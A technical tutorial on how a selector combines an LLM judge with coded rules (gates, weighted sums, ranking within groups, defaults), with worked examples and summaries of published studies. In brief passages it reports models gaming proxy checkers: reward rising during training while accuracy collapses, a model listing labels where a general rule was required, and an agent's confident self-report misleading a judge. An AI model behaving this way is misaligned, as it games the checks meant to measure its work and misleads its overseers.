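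Length limits set relative to another text, such as a cap on a summary's length as a share of its source, are too strict for short texts. If a reference has 100 characters, a candidate of 150 is 50% longer. Adding 250 to both lengths makes the ratio 400/350, so the candidate counts as only 14% longer. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* therefore adds 250 characters in its length ratios.

Very short candidates need their own rule. An empty title is under the length limit, contains no forbidden words, repeats nothing and has no leftover template text. If the only other rule is that the title must include the name "Harbour Bridge", the empty title passes four rules out of five. A better title that is slightly too long and omits the name passes only three. The selector should remove empty candidates before scoring the rest.

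### When a length rule helps the choice

A length rule can offset the preference for long candidates that some cheap judges still show, but it can also overrule a judge that was right. For example, if a customer asks two questions, and a 90-word reply answers one while a 150-word reply answers both, a 120-word limit favours the worse reply.

Comparing the judge's choices with people's choices on pairs of texts of different lengths can show whether a length penalty is likely to help. If the judge prefers the longer text in 70 of 100 pairs and editors do so in 50, a penalty will probably help. If the editors also prefer the longer text in 70, the judge has no excess preference to correct. Without such data, it is safer to enforce only limits that come from the product, such as the space on the page.

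### A date check that fails in both directions

Suppose the news site wants every title about a closure to include a date. A builder writes the pattern `\d{2} [A-Z][a-z]+`, which matches two digits, a space and a capitalized word. It rejects "3 March" because the day has only one digit, but accepts the impossible date "31 February".

Allowing one or two digits and listing the months fixes the first error but not the second. A pattern describes how a date looks, whereas the number of days in a month is a matter for a calendar. The corrected rule uses the pattern only to find the day and month, then asks Python's date library whether that day exists:

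```python
import re
from datetime import date

MONTHS = ["January", "February", "March", "April", "May", "June", "July",
          "August", "September", "October", "November", "December"]
DATE = re.compile(r"\b(\d{1,2})\s+(" + "|".join(MONTHS) + r")\b")

def has_valid_date(title, year):
    found = DATE.findall(title)
    for day, month in found:
        try:
            date(year, MONTHS.index(month) + 1, int(day))
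        except ValueError:
            return False
    return bool(found)
```

The function needs the year because 29 February exists only in leap years.

| Text | Valid date? | First pattern | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | yes | accepts: no | accepts: yes |
| 14 April | yes | accepts: yes | accepts: yes |
| 31 February | no | accepts: yes | accepts: no |
| 20 Buses | no | accepts: yes | accepts: no |
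| 3rd March | yes | accepts: no | accepts: no |

The last row is still wrong, unless the site's style forbids "3rd". Allowing an optional "st", "nd", "rd" or "th" after the digits would fix it.

The corrected rule also accepts title C, "Harbour Bridge to reopen on 3 March after six weeks", because 3 March is a real date. A stricter rule could compare each date with those in the article. *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Hayakawa, Khallaf and colleagues, 2025) included such a check of names and numbers among eight automatic signals for choosing between simplified versions of a text, and used an LLM judge when two versions scored almost the same. The stricter rule would still accept C, because the article mentions 3 March. It would also reject the correct title "Harbour Bridge to reopen on 14 April" if the article gives only the start date and the six-week duration.

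### Precision and recall

*Precision* and *recall* describe a rule's errors. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are good, and recall is the share of good candidates that the rule accepts. For a single rule, "good" means free of the defect the rule looks for, so a title with a valid date counts as good for the date rule even if it is dull.

Suppose an editor finds that 150 of 200 titles contain a valid date. The rule accepts 130 titles, including 126 of those 150. Its precision is 126/130, or 97%, and its recall is 126/150, or 84%. In some test reports, these figures are based on the defects caught instead of the good candidates accepted, which gives different results for the same rule.

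Precision depends on the share of good candidates in the sample. The rule in this example wrongly accepts 4 of 50 bad titles, or 8%. If only 50 of the 200 titles were good, a rule with the same error rates would accept 42 good titles and 12 bad ones, and precision would fall to 78%. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting the share of bad answers accepted and the share of good answers rejected, along with the checker's version and settings.

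Small samples can make a rule look safer than it is. A rule that rejects none of 30 good titles could still wrongly reject up to 11% of good titles overall. That figure is the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. If the rule rejects none of 300 good titles, the upper limit is 1.3%.

### How published checkers perform

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared how well several checkers identified correct answers to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify. Three language models each answered 250 problems, giving 750 responses. The checkers included rule-based ones, an LLM trained to check answers, and a *reward model*, which is trained to give each answer a score. The reward model accepted every answer that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

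| Checker | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules (math_reward) | 97.5% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Better rules (math_verify in the verl library) | 100% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library | 96.1% | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| LLM trained to check answers | 89.3% | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 67.7% | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 78.5% | 62.4% | 18.1% |

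These figures imply that about 386 of the 750 responses were correct. The strict checker accepted about 40 answers, of which 39 were correct. Among the roughly 710 it rejected, 49% were correct, compared with 51% of all responses, so a rejection was almost no evidence that an answer was wrong. A selector could reasonably add points for passing such a check, but removing every candidate that fails would be a mistake. With the better rules, about a quarter of the rejected answers were correct.

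Recall was low partly because Tao and colleagues used a benchmark that includes many problems chosen for answer formats that cause wrong rejections.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on more ordinary problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the responses by comparing them with the known answers. Its labels matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, so a builder with a known answer for each item could reasonably have a model do most of the labelling. All three checkers had a precision of at least 99%, but recall ranged from 78% to 95%. On questions from science and other fields, recall fell to between 35% and 58%. One checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, which is the same angle.

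Recall was lower on answers from stronger models. A rule that worked well with one generator therefore needs another test when the generator changes.

Huang and colleagues also had a model recheck only the rejected answers. On the hardest mathematics dataset, one small model trained for this task raised recall from 88% to 98% and lowered precision from 99% to 98%. But many such models were easy to fool. When the answer was a meaningless symbol such as an opening brace, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted it 44% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. A rule that removes candidates without any words would stop these answers from reaching the judge.

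Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct responses differed in language, format or notation. A rule that tests only a proxy for quality, such as length, is more likely to accept bad answers. In one logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether their output gave the right labels. One model listed the labels instead of a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

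Rules that an LLM writes still need testing. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, tests that an LLM wrote to repair a code benchmark were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the benchmark's own solution.

### Testing a rule without labels

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers without labelling anything by hand. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct mathematics answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checker set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. In one set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop to a correct answer could make the checker reject it.

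Changing a correct answer to a wrong one tests whether a checker accepts answers it should reject. Xin changed whole-number answers by one, and one checker accepted 16% of the altered answers. The checker allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, or one part in 10,000, so it accepted every altered answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller.

A builder can test the date rule in the same way. Adding a space at the end of a title, or replacing an ordinary space with a non-breaking one, should not change the verdict. Changing "3 March" to "33 March" should make the rule reject the title.

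Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, because otherwise a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would seem to reject them all correctly. One checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the meaning-preserving rewrites but accepted all the others. A crashed rule, like a failed call to the judge, should count as "no result" and not against the candidate.

### Removing a candidate or lowering its score

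A rule should remove a candidate only if the defect makes the candidate unusable and tests show that the rule rarely rejects good ones. A customer reply that contains "[Name]" is unusable, and a search for that exact string is almost never wrong. A title of 62 characters may still be the best one available, so exceeding a preferred length should only lower its score. The date rule should also only lower a candidate's score until it recognizes the common ways of writing a date.

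Errors add up across gates. If each of five gates wrongly removes 5% of good candidates, and their errors are independent, only about 77% of good candidates survive all five.

A gate's errors also tend to occur together on candidates for the same input. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among rule failures on eight answers to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. A generator that writes "3rd March" in one title will probably do so in the others, and a date gate that wrongly rejects this format will then remove them all. Builders should therefore measure how often a gate leaves no candidate, as well as its overall error rate.

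### Rules beside a judge in a published system

*AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a system that writes social-media posts. Code checks the output's structure, title length, search-tag format and numerical claims, and checks for prohibited expressions. An LLM judge scores how well a post fits the task and the brand, and assesses its factual accuracy.

In a test with 96 invented tasks, the system produced 864 candidates. All of them passed the checks for tag format and prohibited expressions, and 863 passed the title-length check. Human reviewers found at least one factual error or broken requirement in 63 of the 240 candidates they reviewed, or 26%. This figure is rough, because the first two reviewers disagreed so often that a third had to settle many cases, but it is far above the failure rate on the three coded checks. The system can send a faulty post back for repair,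 but Zhao and colleagues switched this step off for the test.

Rules that nearly every candidate passes can catch a rare but serious defect, but they don't help to choose among the candidates that pass. They also reduce the effect of more useful rules on the rule score. If a selector has three rules that every candidate passes and one that separates good titles from bad, failing the useful rule lowers the score from 1 to 0.75, whereas it would lower the score to 0 if it were the only rule. Rules that are almost never failed therefore work better as gates, which remove failing candidates and don't count toward the rule score, provided that the defect is serious enough to justify removal.

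## Five ways to combine the judge with the rules

Once every candidate has a judge score and a rule score, the selector combines them to choose one candidate. The five procedures in this section differ mainly in how much the judge can override the rules.

Suppose an online shop generates five replies to a customer who wants to return a broken lamp. The shop has four rules. A reply should have at most 120 words, because the chat window cuts off the rest. It should also contain the order number, link to the returns page and avoid banned phrases. The judge ranks the replies B, A, D, C, E.

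| Reply | s | At most 120 words | Order number | Returns link | No banned phrase | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | no | yes | no | yes | 0.50 |
| C | 0.25 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| D | 0.50 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.75 |
| E | 0.00 | yes | no | no | no | 0.25 |

The judge likes B because it is friendly and thorough, but the customer would not see the end of it.

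### Weighted sum

The simplest method adds the two scores:

combined score = w·s + (1 − w)·h

With w = 0.7, B scores 0.85, A 0.825, D 0.575, C 0.475 and E 0.075, so the shop sends B. Each place in the judge's ranking adds 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, while each failed rule subtracts 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. B's one-place lead over A therefore outweighs its two failed rules. A would have won with any w below two thirds.

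In a weighted sum, a strong enough preference from the judge can outweigh any rule, and enough failed rules can outweigh the judge. If B had also contained a banned phrase, its score would have dropped to 0.775 and A would have won. This is useful when the rules are unreliable, because a good reply that wrongly fails a rule loses only 0.075, which a higher judge score can easily offset. A weighted sum also suits preferences such as "mentions the product by name" or "ends with a question", which each matter a little and add up.

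The drawback of a sum is that a reply can lose points for a serious defect and earn them back on trivial matters. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes this problem in training models to answer search queries. When many scores are summed, the model can raise its total through those that are easy to improve, such as scores based on length, at the expense of basic requirements such as factual consistency. A selector doesn't train the generator, but it can likewise pick a candidate that is strong on the easy criteria over one that is strong on the important ones.

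### Gate, then judge

A gate removes candidates with a serious defect, and the judge chooses among the rest:

```python
survivors = [c for c in candidates if passes_gates(c)]
winner = max(survivors, key=judge_score)
```

With the length limit as the only gate, B drops out and A wins. The judge can override every rule except a gate. If it had ranked D above A, the shop would have sent D, which lacks the returns link. The code stops with an error if no candidate passes the gate, so the selector needs a fallback for that case too.

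Coded gates should normally run before the judge, because every candidate they remove saves judge calls. Candidates that cannot win could also change the other candidates' points if they stayed in the pairwise comparisons.

Savings of this kind can be large when candidates are long. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent open coding agents choose among several attempts to fix a software bug. An LLM trained to check such attempts reads and scores them all, and the selector keeps the better half. The selector then runs the project's existing tests, followed by tests written by an LLM, and picks the survivor with the highest score from the checking LLM. With 16 attempts per bug, one agent used about 1,050,000 tokens to check the attempts and about 850,000 to write them.

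Han and colleagues replaced the first reading with a filter that reuses numbers the generating model had already computed. The checking LLM then read only the attempts that passed both the filter and the tests. For that agent, token use fell from about 827,000 to 181,000 per bug, while the share of bugs fixed went from 59.3% to 60.1%. Their filter is trained, but a few coded rules can do the same job for titles or customer replies.

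#### Gates that lower a score instead of removing a candidate

A softer kind of gate multiplies scores instead of adding them:

combined score = (average of the ordinary scores) × (each critical score)

Multiplying the scores means that a critical score near 0 brings the product close to 0, however good the other scores are. A candidate with a minor weakness loses some of its score but can still be chosen. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* uses this type of gate for its basic requirements.

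*FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested multiplying scores together on 1,829 replies to people seeking emotional support. Each reply had five scores, including two critical ones for the support strategy and the final response. A reply counted as a critical failure if either critical score was in the lowest quarter of all replies. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the 457 replies with the highest plain average and none of the 457 with the highest product.

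That result was almost guaranteed, because the definition of failure uses the two scores that the formula multiplies. The benefit was much smaller within each prompt, which is the comparison that matters more to a selector. The plain average ranked a critical failure first on 14.9% of the 369 prompts, and the product did so on 11.1%. Some prompts may have had only weak replies, which no formula can fix. All five scores came from models, so the experiment doesn't show how well coded rules would work as factors.

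Multiplication can also give the judge more power than intended. When s comes from a ranking, the last candidate gets s = 0 and a product of 0, even if it passes every rule. With two candidates, the judge's second choice always scores 0, so the judge alone decides the winner unless its first choice has a rule score of 0. Rescaling s to a range such as 0.5 to 1 before multiplying avoids this.

### Ranking within groups formed by the rules

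In this method the rules divide the candidates into groups, and the judge only ranks candidates within the same group. The simplest grouping is by the number of rules passed:

```python
winner = max(candidates, key=lambda c: (rules_passed(c), judge_score(c)))
```

Python compares the first number in each pair and uses the second only when the first numbers are equal. A and C pass all four rules, and A has the higher judge score of the two, so A wins. B's judge score is higher still, but it has no effect because B fails at least one rule. The code counts rules instead of comparing weighted rule scores because rounding can make two equal scores differ in the last decimal place, which would separate candidates that should tie.

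The judge cannot override any rule here, even a trivial one. If A had lacked the order number, C would have won as the only reply to pass all four rules, although the judge ranked it fourth. A builder can avoid this by using only the important rules to form the groups. Unlike a gate, this method always selects a candidate. If none passes every rule, the selector takes the best of the next group.

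*R2E-Gym* (2025) used this method to choose among 26 attempts to fix each bug in a standard collection. The rules were software tests, and the judge was a model trained to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely an attempt was to be correct. The selector added this estimate to the number of tests passed. Because the estimate is never worth more than one test, in practice it only separates attempts that pass the same number of tests.

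| Selection method | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Model's estimate alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Tests first, then the model's estimate | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

With a single attempt as the baseline for a random pick, combining the tests and the model captured about 55% of the possible gain, compared with 31% for the tests alone and 28% for the model alone. The two probably worked well together because they had different weaknesses. The tests often could not separate the leading attempts, because for most bugs fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for correct and incorrect ones.

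The model could separate them, but it relied heavily on the coding agent's record of its own work. Without that record, the model's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though the correctness of a fix depends only on the code. An agent that confidently reports success can therefore mislead the model, but its report does not affect test results.

For a few bugs, up to 10% of the LLM-written tests passed incorrect fixes and failed correct ones. *R2E-Gym* first discards attempts that the model ranks low, so that a faulty test can't promote them. This step raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, a difference of only six bugs if the collection has 500, as the widely used version does.

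### Sums and groups compared in training

Tao and colleagues directly compared plain sums with ranking within groups, but in training rather than selection. During this type of training, a model writes several answers to each problem and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The rule was code that compared each answer with the known answer to a mathematics problem. The other score, r, came from a reward model rather than an LLM judge.

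Their method rescales the reward model's scores separately for the answers that pass the rule and those that fail:

u = (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min + ε)

score if the rule fails = −α + 2αu

score if the rule passes = 1 − β + 2βu

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest reward-model scores in the same group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constants α and β set how far scores can spread within each group. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers, so failing answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing answers between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, the reward model can't lift a failing answer above a passing one.

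The table shows the percentage of test problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved after training with different scores. The rule weight in a plain sum corresponds to 1 − w.

| Score used in training | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, rule weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, rule weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
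| Sum, rule weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Groups | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Groups, with more weight on harder problems | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best plain sum of the rule and reward model scores did barely better than the rule alone. Ranking within groups did better on both kinds of test. The method in the last row also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely, so the row above it is probably the fairer comparison with the sums.

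The hard-to-verify test has 250 problems, so the 8-point gap between the best sum and plain grouping is 20 problems. Another hard test supports the result: the full method solved 59.3%, while training on the rule alone solved 53.1%. Using a reward model about ten times larger made little difference to the scores, which were 62.8 on the easy tests and 71.4 on the hard one. This suggests that the gain came from how the method combined the scores rather than from the scorer's quality.

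The advantage depends on the rule being right. The results in the table come from training on problems that the rule could check reliably. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems whose answers the rule had failed to verify, grouping scored 59.0 on the same hard test and the reward model alone 59.2.

The difference is probably smaller in selection than in training. Training uses every answer's score, including those of the failures, and letting the reward model rank the failing answers raised the results from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the hard one. A selector keeps only the top candidate, so the ranking of failures matters only if no candidate passes.

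Training also gives the model many chances to exploit the scorer's mistakes. In one run on hard-to-verify problems, the average reward kept rising while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. Picking one of five replies gives far fewer chances to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a plain sum may do less harm in selection than it did in training.

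Limiting one score by another doesn't always help in training either. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* trained a small model with a weighted average of seven scores for each step of its reasoning. If the score for logic or for factual support was too low, the lower of those two replaced the average. This worked no better than ordinary training. The experiment was small, with only two answers per problem in its main runs, so it does not refute the result of Tao and colleagues.

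### Rules as a tie-breaker

Swapping the two numbers in the code for groups puts the judge first:

```python
winner = max(candidates, key=lambda c: (judge_score(c), rules_passed(c)))
```

The rules now matter only when two or more candidates share the judge's top score. In the example, B wins because it alone has the top score. A higher judge score overrides every rule, so this method offers no protection when the judge wrongly scores a bad candidate above the rest.

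When the rules are used to break ties, how often they matter depends on how the judge works. They have no effect if the judge ranks all the candidates without ties. Ties are common when the judge scores candidates one at a time, and with a judge like the one Landesberg tested, the rules help decide nearly every choice. Switching the same selector to pairwise comparisons may therefore leave the rules with no effect, even though nobody has changed them.

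Rules used to break ties should be related to quality. Landesberg's experiment with response length showed that a tie-breaker can change many choices without improving them much. For the shop, the returns link would be a good tie-breaker, because a reply with the link is more useful than an otherwise equal reply without it.

Treating small differences in judge score as ties gives the rules more influence. The selector takes every candidate within a certain margin of the top judge score and picks the one that passes the most rules. In the example, a margin of 0.25 puts A in a tie with B, and A wins because it passes more rules. The selector should measure the margin from the top score and not between neighbouring scores, because a chain of small differences could connect the best candidate to a much worse one.

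Landesberg's data partly support using a margin. In direct comparisons, GPT-5 picked the better answer in 66.3% of pairs that differed only slightly in quality and in 94.1% of those that differed a lot. The judge is therefore least reliable when the answers are close in quality, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm. But a selector can measure only the gap between the judge's scores, and in the same study that gap was a poor predictor of whether the judge was right. A margin therefore needs testing on labelled examples.

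### A default that the judge can replace only with support

The last method starts from a candidate that the selector will use unless there is a good reason to change it. The judge can propose a replacement, but a separate check has to support it:

```python
winner = default
proposal = judge_first_choice(candidates)
if check(proposal) and not check(default):
    winner = proposal
```

The default might be the first candidate generated, a standard template or the answer that most candidates share. For titles and customer replies, the candidate most similar to the others could replace the majority answer.

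Suppose the shop's default is D and the check looks for the returns link. D lacks the link, so the judge can propose a replacement. But its first choice, B, also lacks the link, so the shop sends D even though A would have passed. The selector can find A by going down the judge's ranking until a candidate passes the check. This change is sensible when the check is reliable.

This method limits the judge more than a gate does, because the judge has no influence when the default passes the check. A gate lets the judge choose any surviving candidate, including one worse than what the shop would have sent without a judge.

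#### The same judge with and without limits

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* tested the method on questions with short factual answers. The default was the most common answer among four candidates. An answer passed the check if it appeared word for word in documents retrieved for the question. If the default failed and the judge's choice passed, the selector took the judge's choice. If both failed, the selector could use a new answer from a separate model call, provided that answer passed.

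A word-for-word search of the documents can turn a correct default into an error only if it finds the wrong answer but not the right one. This can happen because the search rejects correct paraphrases and doesn't test whether the passage answers the question. For example, a passage about Gulf cities may mention Dubai without saying it is the capital of Qatar.

The judge was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and a 3-billion-parameter model generated the candidates. The two larger tests used 500 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K and 300 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from more than one document. The third is the 30-question HotpotQA test mentioned earlier, which Zhang, Goel and Ahmad ran once after finalizing the method. The table gives the number of correct answers.

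| Selection method | GSM8K (500) | HotpotQA (300) | HotpotQA (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 277 | 46 | 4 |
| Most common answer | 279 | 46 | 6 |
| Judge without limits | 284 | 47 | 3 |
| Default with a check | 291 | 52 | 8 |

The limited method came first in all three tests, but its lead over the unlimited judge was never large enough to rule out chance. If the two methods were equally good, differences at least this large would occur about 14% of the time on GSM8K and 6% of the time in each HotpotQA test. The evidence that the limited method beats choosing the most common answer is stronger in the two larger tests, where leads at least as large would arise by chance between 3% and 4% of the time. On the 30 questions, it led the most common answer by only two, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about half the time.

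The GSM8K result also provides no evidence about limiting a judge, because the selector never used the judge's choice for mathematics. It used either a separately calculated answer that passed an arithmetic check or the most common answer, and the gain came from another attempt at the problem.

Of the 30 questions, the method kept the default on 22, took the judge's choice on 4 and used a new answer on 4. Two of these eight changes turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and the other six replaced one wrong answer with another. The judge without limits could choose only from the four candidates, so part of the difference between three and eight correct answers may come from the new answers rather than the limits.

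The evidence therefore supports the method's safety more strongly than its gains. The judge in this test was poor, and a default protects the selector from a poor judge. With a stronger judge, the same limits would do more harm because the selector would ignore many good choices.

#### A simple ranking as the check

The check can rank the candidates instead of passing or failing them. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a simple statistical method to answer 719 medical exam questions, each with five possible diagnoses. GPT-4o extracts the patient's symptoms from the question, and the statistical method ranks the diagnoses by how often they appear near those symptoms in a large collection of text. The top-ranked diagnosis is the default, and the language model's answer replaces it only if that answer ranks in the top three.

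| Method | LLaMA 65B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 47.0% | 44.1% |
| Statistical method alone | 44.5% | 46.7% |
| Combination | 50.8% | 47.3% |

With LLaMA, the combination scored higher than either part alone, and both gains were statistically significant. However, nearly half of its 3.8-point gain over the language model came from filling in missing answers. LLaMA gave no readable answer to 32 questions, and using the statistical method for only those questions would have raised its score from 47.0% to 48.8%. The check added the other 2 points. With OLMo, neither gain was statistically significant.

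Combining the two methods could help because they were often right on different questions. With LLaMA, both were right on 24.2% of the questions, only the language model on 22.8%, and only the statistical method on 20.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either method gave it would have resulted in 67.3% accuracy, and the combination achieved less than half of that possible gain.

The best strictness for the check depended on whether the language model or its statistical partner was stronger. LLaMA was better than its partner, and accepting answers from the top three worked best. OLMo was worse than its partner, and accepting only the top two raised the result from 47.3% to 49.4%. Jia and colleagues had fixed the top three as their main setting because it is the middle of five. The 49.4% comes from trying every setting on the same questions, so it is probably a little too high.

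These were older models answering exam questions, not judges comparing generated texts. But a selector can use the same idea by defaulting to the candidate with the highest rule score and accepting the judge's first choice only if it is among the top few on the rules. In the shop example, B is fourth of five on the rules, so a top-three check would reject it. A and C tie for first, so the selector would also need a tie-breaker to set the default.

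#### Is the default better than the judge?

Before letting a judge replace a default answer, a builder should test on labelled examples whether the judge's choices are better. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026), on a system for a biomedical question-answering contest, recommends a simple version of this test. When several models each supply a candidate, the judge's choices should score at least as well as always using the best single model's answer, since otherwise the judge costs money and makes the results worse.

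The paper reports that judges often fail this test. Its own judge fell short by 0.006 on two types of question, each scored from 0 to 1. Differences that small may not be real, but even a tie would be a reason to avoid the cost of the judge. On 30 HotpotQA questions, the judge without limits would have failed even when compared with always taking the first answer.

### Choosing among the methods

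The choice depends mostly on how reliable the rules are compared with the judge and how much harm a wrong choice can do. A selector can also combine methods. The shop could use the length limit as a gate, because a reply that the window cuts off is useless, and then use a weighted sum for the other three rules. If the gate runs first, A gets a judge score of 1 in the ranking of the four remaining replies and wins at any weight.

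A weighted sum suits rules that describe preferences, as many do. It did poorly in some of the comparisons above, where a rule was nearly always right about something essential or a score measured a quality the text could not do without. But if the shop's rules were a preferred length, a friendly greeting, the customer's name and a closing question, no single failure would justify rejecting the best reply. Ranking within groups would put a dull reply that passes all four rules ahead of an excellent one that passes three. A sum lets the excellent reply win and still uses the rules to separate replies with nearly equal judge scores.

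| Method | Choice in the example | What the judge can override | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | B | Any rule, if the judge's preference is strong enough | The rules express soft preferences and none deserves a veto |
| Gate, then judge | A | Every rule that is not a gate | A few defects make a candidate unusable, and code detects them reliably |
| Judge within rule groups | A | No rule used to form the groups | The rules cover most of what matters and rarely make mistakes, but many candidates pass the same ones |
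| Rules as tie-breaker | B | Every rule, unless the judge's top scores tie | Tests show that the judge is more reliable than the rules, and its scores often tie |
| Default with a check | D, or A if the judge can propose its next choice | The default, but only if the check supports the change | A good default exists, and a bad replacement costs more than a missed improvement |

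## Choosing the weights

A weighted sum needs a value for w, the share given to the judge score, and a small change in w can change the winner. In the lamp example, the shop sends reply B at w = 0.7 and reply A at w = 0.6.

### Where the winner changes

Suppose one candidate is ahead of another by Δh on the rule score and behind it by Δs on the judge score. The rules add (1 − w)Δh to its lead and the judge takes away wΔs, so it wins only if

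w < Δh/(Δh + Δs)

Reply A scores 0.5 higher than B on the rules and 0.25 lower with the judge, so the preferred reply switches at w = 0.5/0.75, the two thirds mentioned earlier. At w = 0.6, A wins by 0.85 to 0.80.

The same w has a different effect in different selectors, because the gap between neighbouring ranks depends on the number of candidates and the score for passing one rule depends on the number of rules. The table gives the switching point for a candidate that passes one more rule than its rival but is one place lower in the judge's ranking.

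| Candidates | 4 rules | 10 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

With four rules and w = 0.6, passing one more rule outweighs ranking one place higher with the judge when there are ten candidates, but not when there are five. A builder who adds rules or generates more candidates therefore has to choose w again.

The combined score can also be written as h + w(s − h), so each candidate's score is a straight line in w. The candidate with the highest line wins, so each candidate wins over at most one unbroken range of w. In the example, A wins from just above 0 to 0.667 and B wins from there to 1. D can't win at any weight, because A beats it on both scores. A balanced candidate can also lose at every weight. If one candidate scores 1 with the judge and 0 on the rules, and another scores the reverse, a third with 0.45 on both never wins, although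 it may be the only one worth sending. A gate would handle that case better than any choice of w.

### The stated weight is not the real one

A score can only affect the choice if it differs between candidates. One way to measure the judge's real influence is to multiply each score's spread by its weight and take the judge's share:

effective weight = wσₛ/(wσₛ + (1 − w)σₕ)

Here σₛ and σₕ are the standard deviations of the judge and rule scores among the candidates for one input. Suppose the judge had scored the five replies directly, giving B 0.90, A 0.88, D 0.86, C 0.84 and E 0.80. The order is the same as before, but the scores are much closer together.

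| Judge score at w = 0.7 | σₛ | σₕ | Effective weight of the judge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ranks | 0.354 | 0.292 | 74% | B |
| Raw scores | 0.034 | 0.292 | 22% | A |

With the raw scores, B drops from first place to fourth and would need a w above 0.96 to win. The configuration file would show 0.7 in both cases.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes the same problem in university admissions. Viable applicants had test scores from 500 to 800 and grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0, so adding the two without first putting them on a common scale would make the grades almost irrelevant.

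*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) trains a chat model on the sum of two scores, one from a reward model and one equal to the share of rules an answer passes, with every rule counting the same. To bring the rule share to the size of the reward model's score, Wang and Xiong multiply it by 10 and subtract 7.5 before adding it. Subtracting 7.5 doesn't affect which answer scores highest, but multiplying by 10 makes each rule count ten times as much. The trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for length, against 16.8% for the best version trained without the rules. Wang and Xiong also report worse results without the scaling, but their text and table label the variants differently, so the scaling's separate effect is unclear.

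One language model wrote this system's rules and another checks them, so they are not rules in the sense used here. When Wang and Xiong repeated the checks 100 times at a temperature of 1, the more common verdict made up only about 83% of the verdicts on average. They set the temperature to 0 in training. The checking model also passes an answer on a rule only if the answer is concise, whatever the rule is about. A long answer can therefore fail every rule, which gives length far more weight than a single rule would have.

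### Rescaling and its side effects

The obvious remedy is to rescale both scores before adding them. *Min–max rescaling*, the method already mentioned, stretches each group's scores to run from 0 to 1. *Standardizing* instead subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Both work well enough in a large group, but they can give odd results with only a handful of candidates, which is all a selector usually has.

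With only two candidates, min–max rescaling turns each pair of scores into 0 and 1, however far apart they were. If the judge and the rules prefer different candidates, the choice therefore always switches at a weight of 0.5. Standardizing gives the same switching point.

In a group of five, one bad candidate can change which of two others wins. If the shop rescales the raw judge scores and the rule scores, the switching point between A and B is 0.77, so B wins at w = 0.8. Now suppose the judge gives the bad reply E a score of 0.20 instead of 0.80. Rescaling then puts the judge scores of A and B closer together, which raises the switching point to 0.96, so A wins at w = 0.8 even though neither A nor B has changed. Scores based on ranks avoid this particular problem because E is last either way.

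Rescaling can also exaggerate a minor failure. Suppose four replies pass all four rules and a fifth fails one, so the four have a rule score of 1 and the fifth has 0.75. Min–max rescaling changes the 0.75 to 0, as if the fifth reply had failed every rule.

It is safer to set the scale once, from a few hundred past inputs, and use it for every group. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar to combine dozens of imperfect scorers. For reward models, it maps the 5th percentile of scores to 0 and the 95th to 1, so a few extreme values can't stretch the scale. A selector that uses this method should allow scores above 1, because capping them would create ties among the best candidates, which it needs to tell apart.

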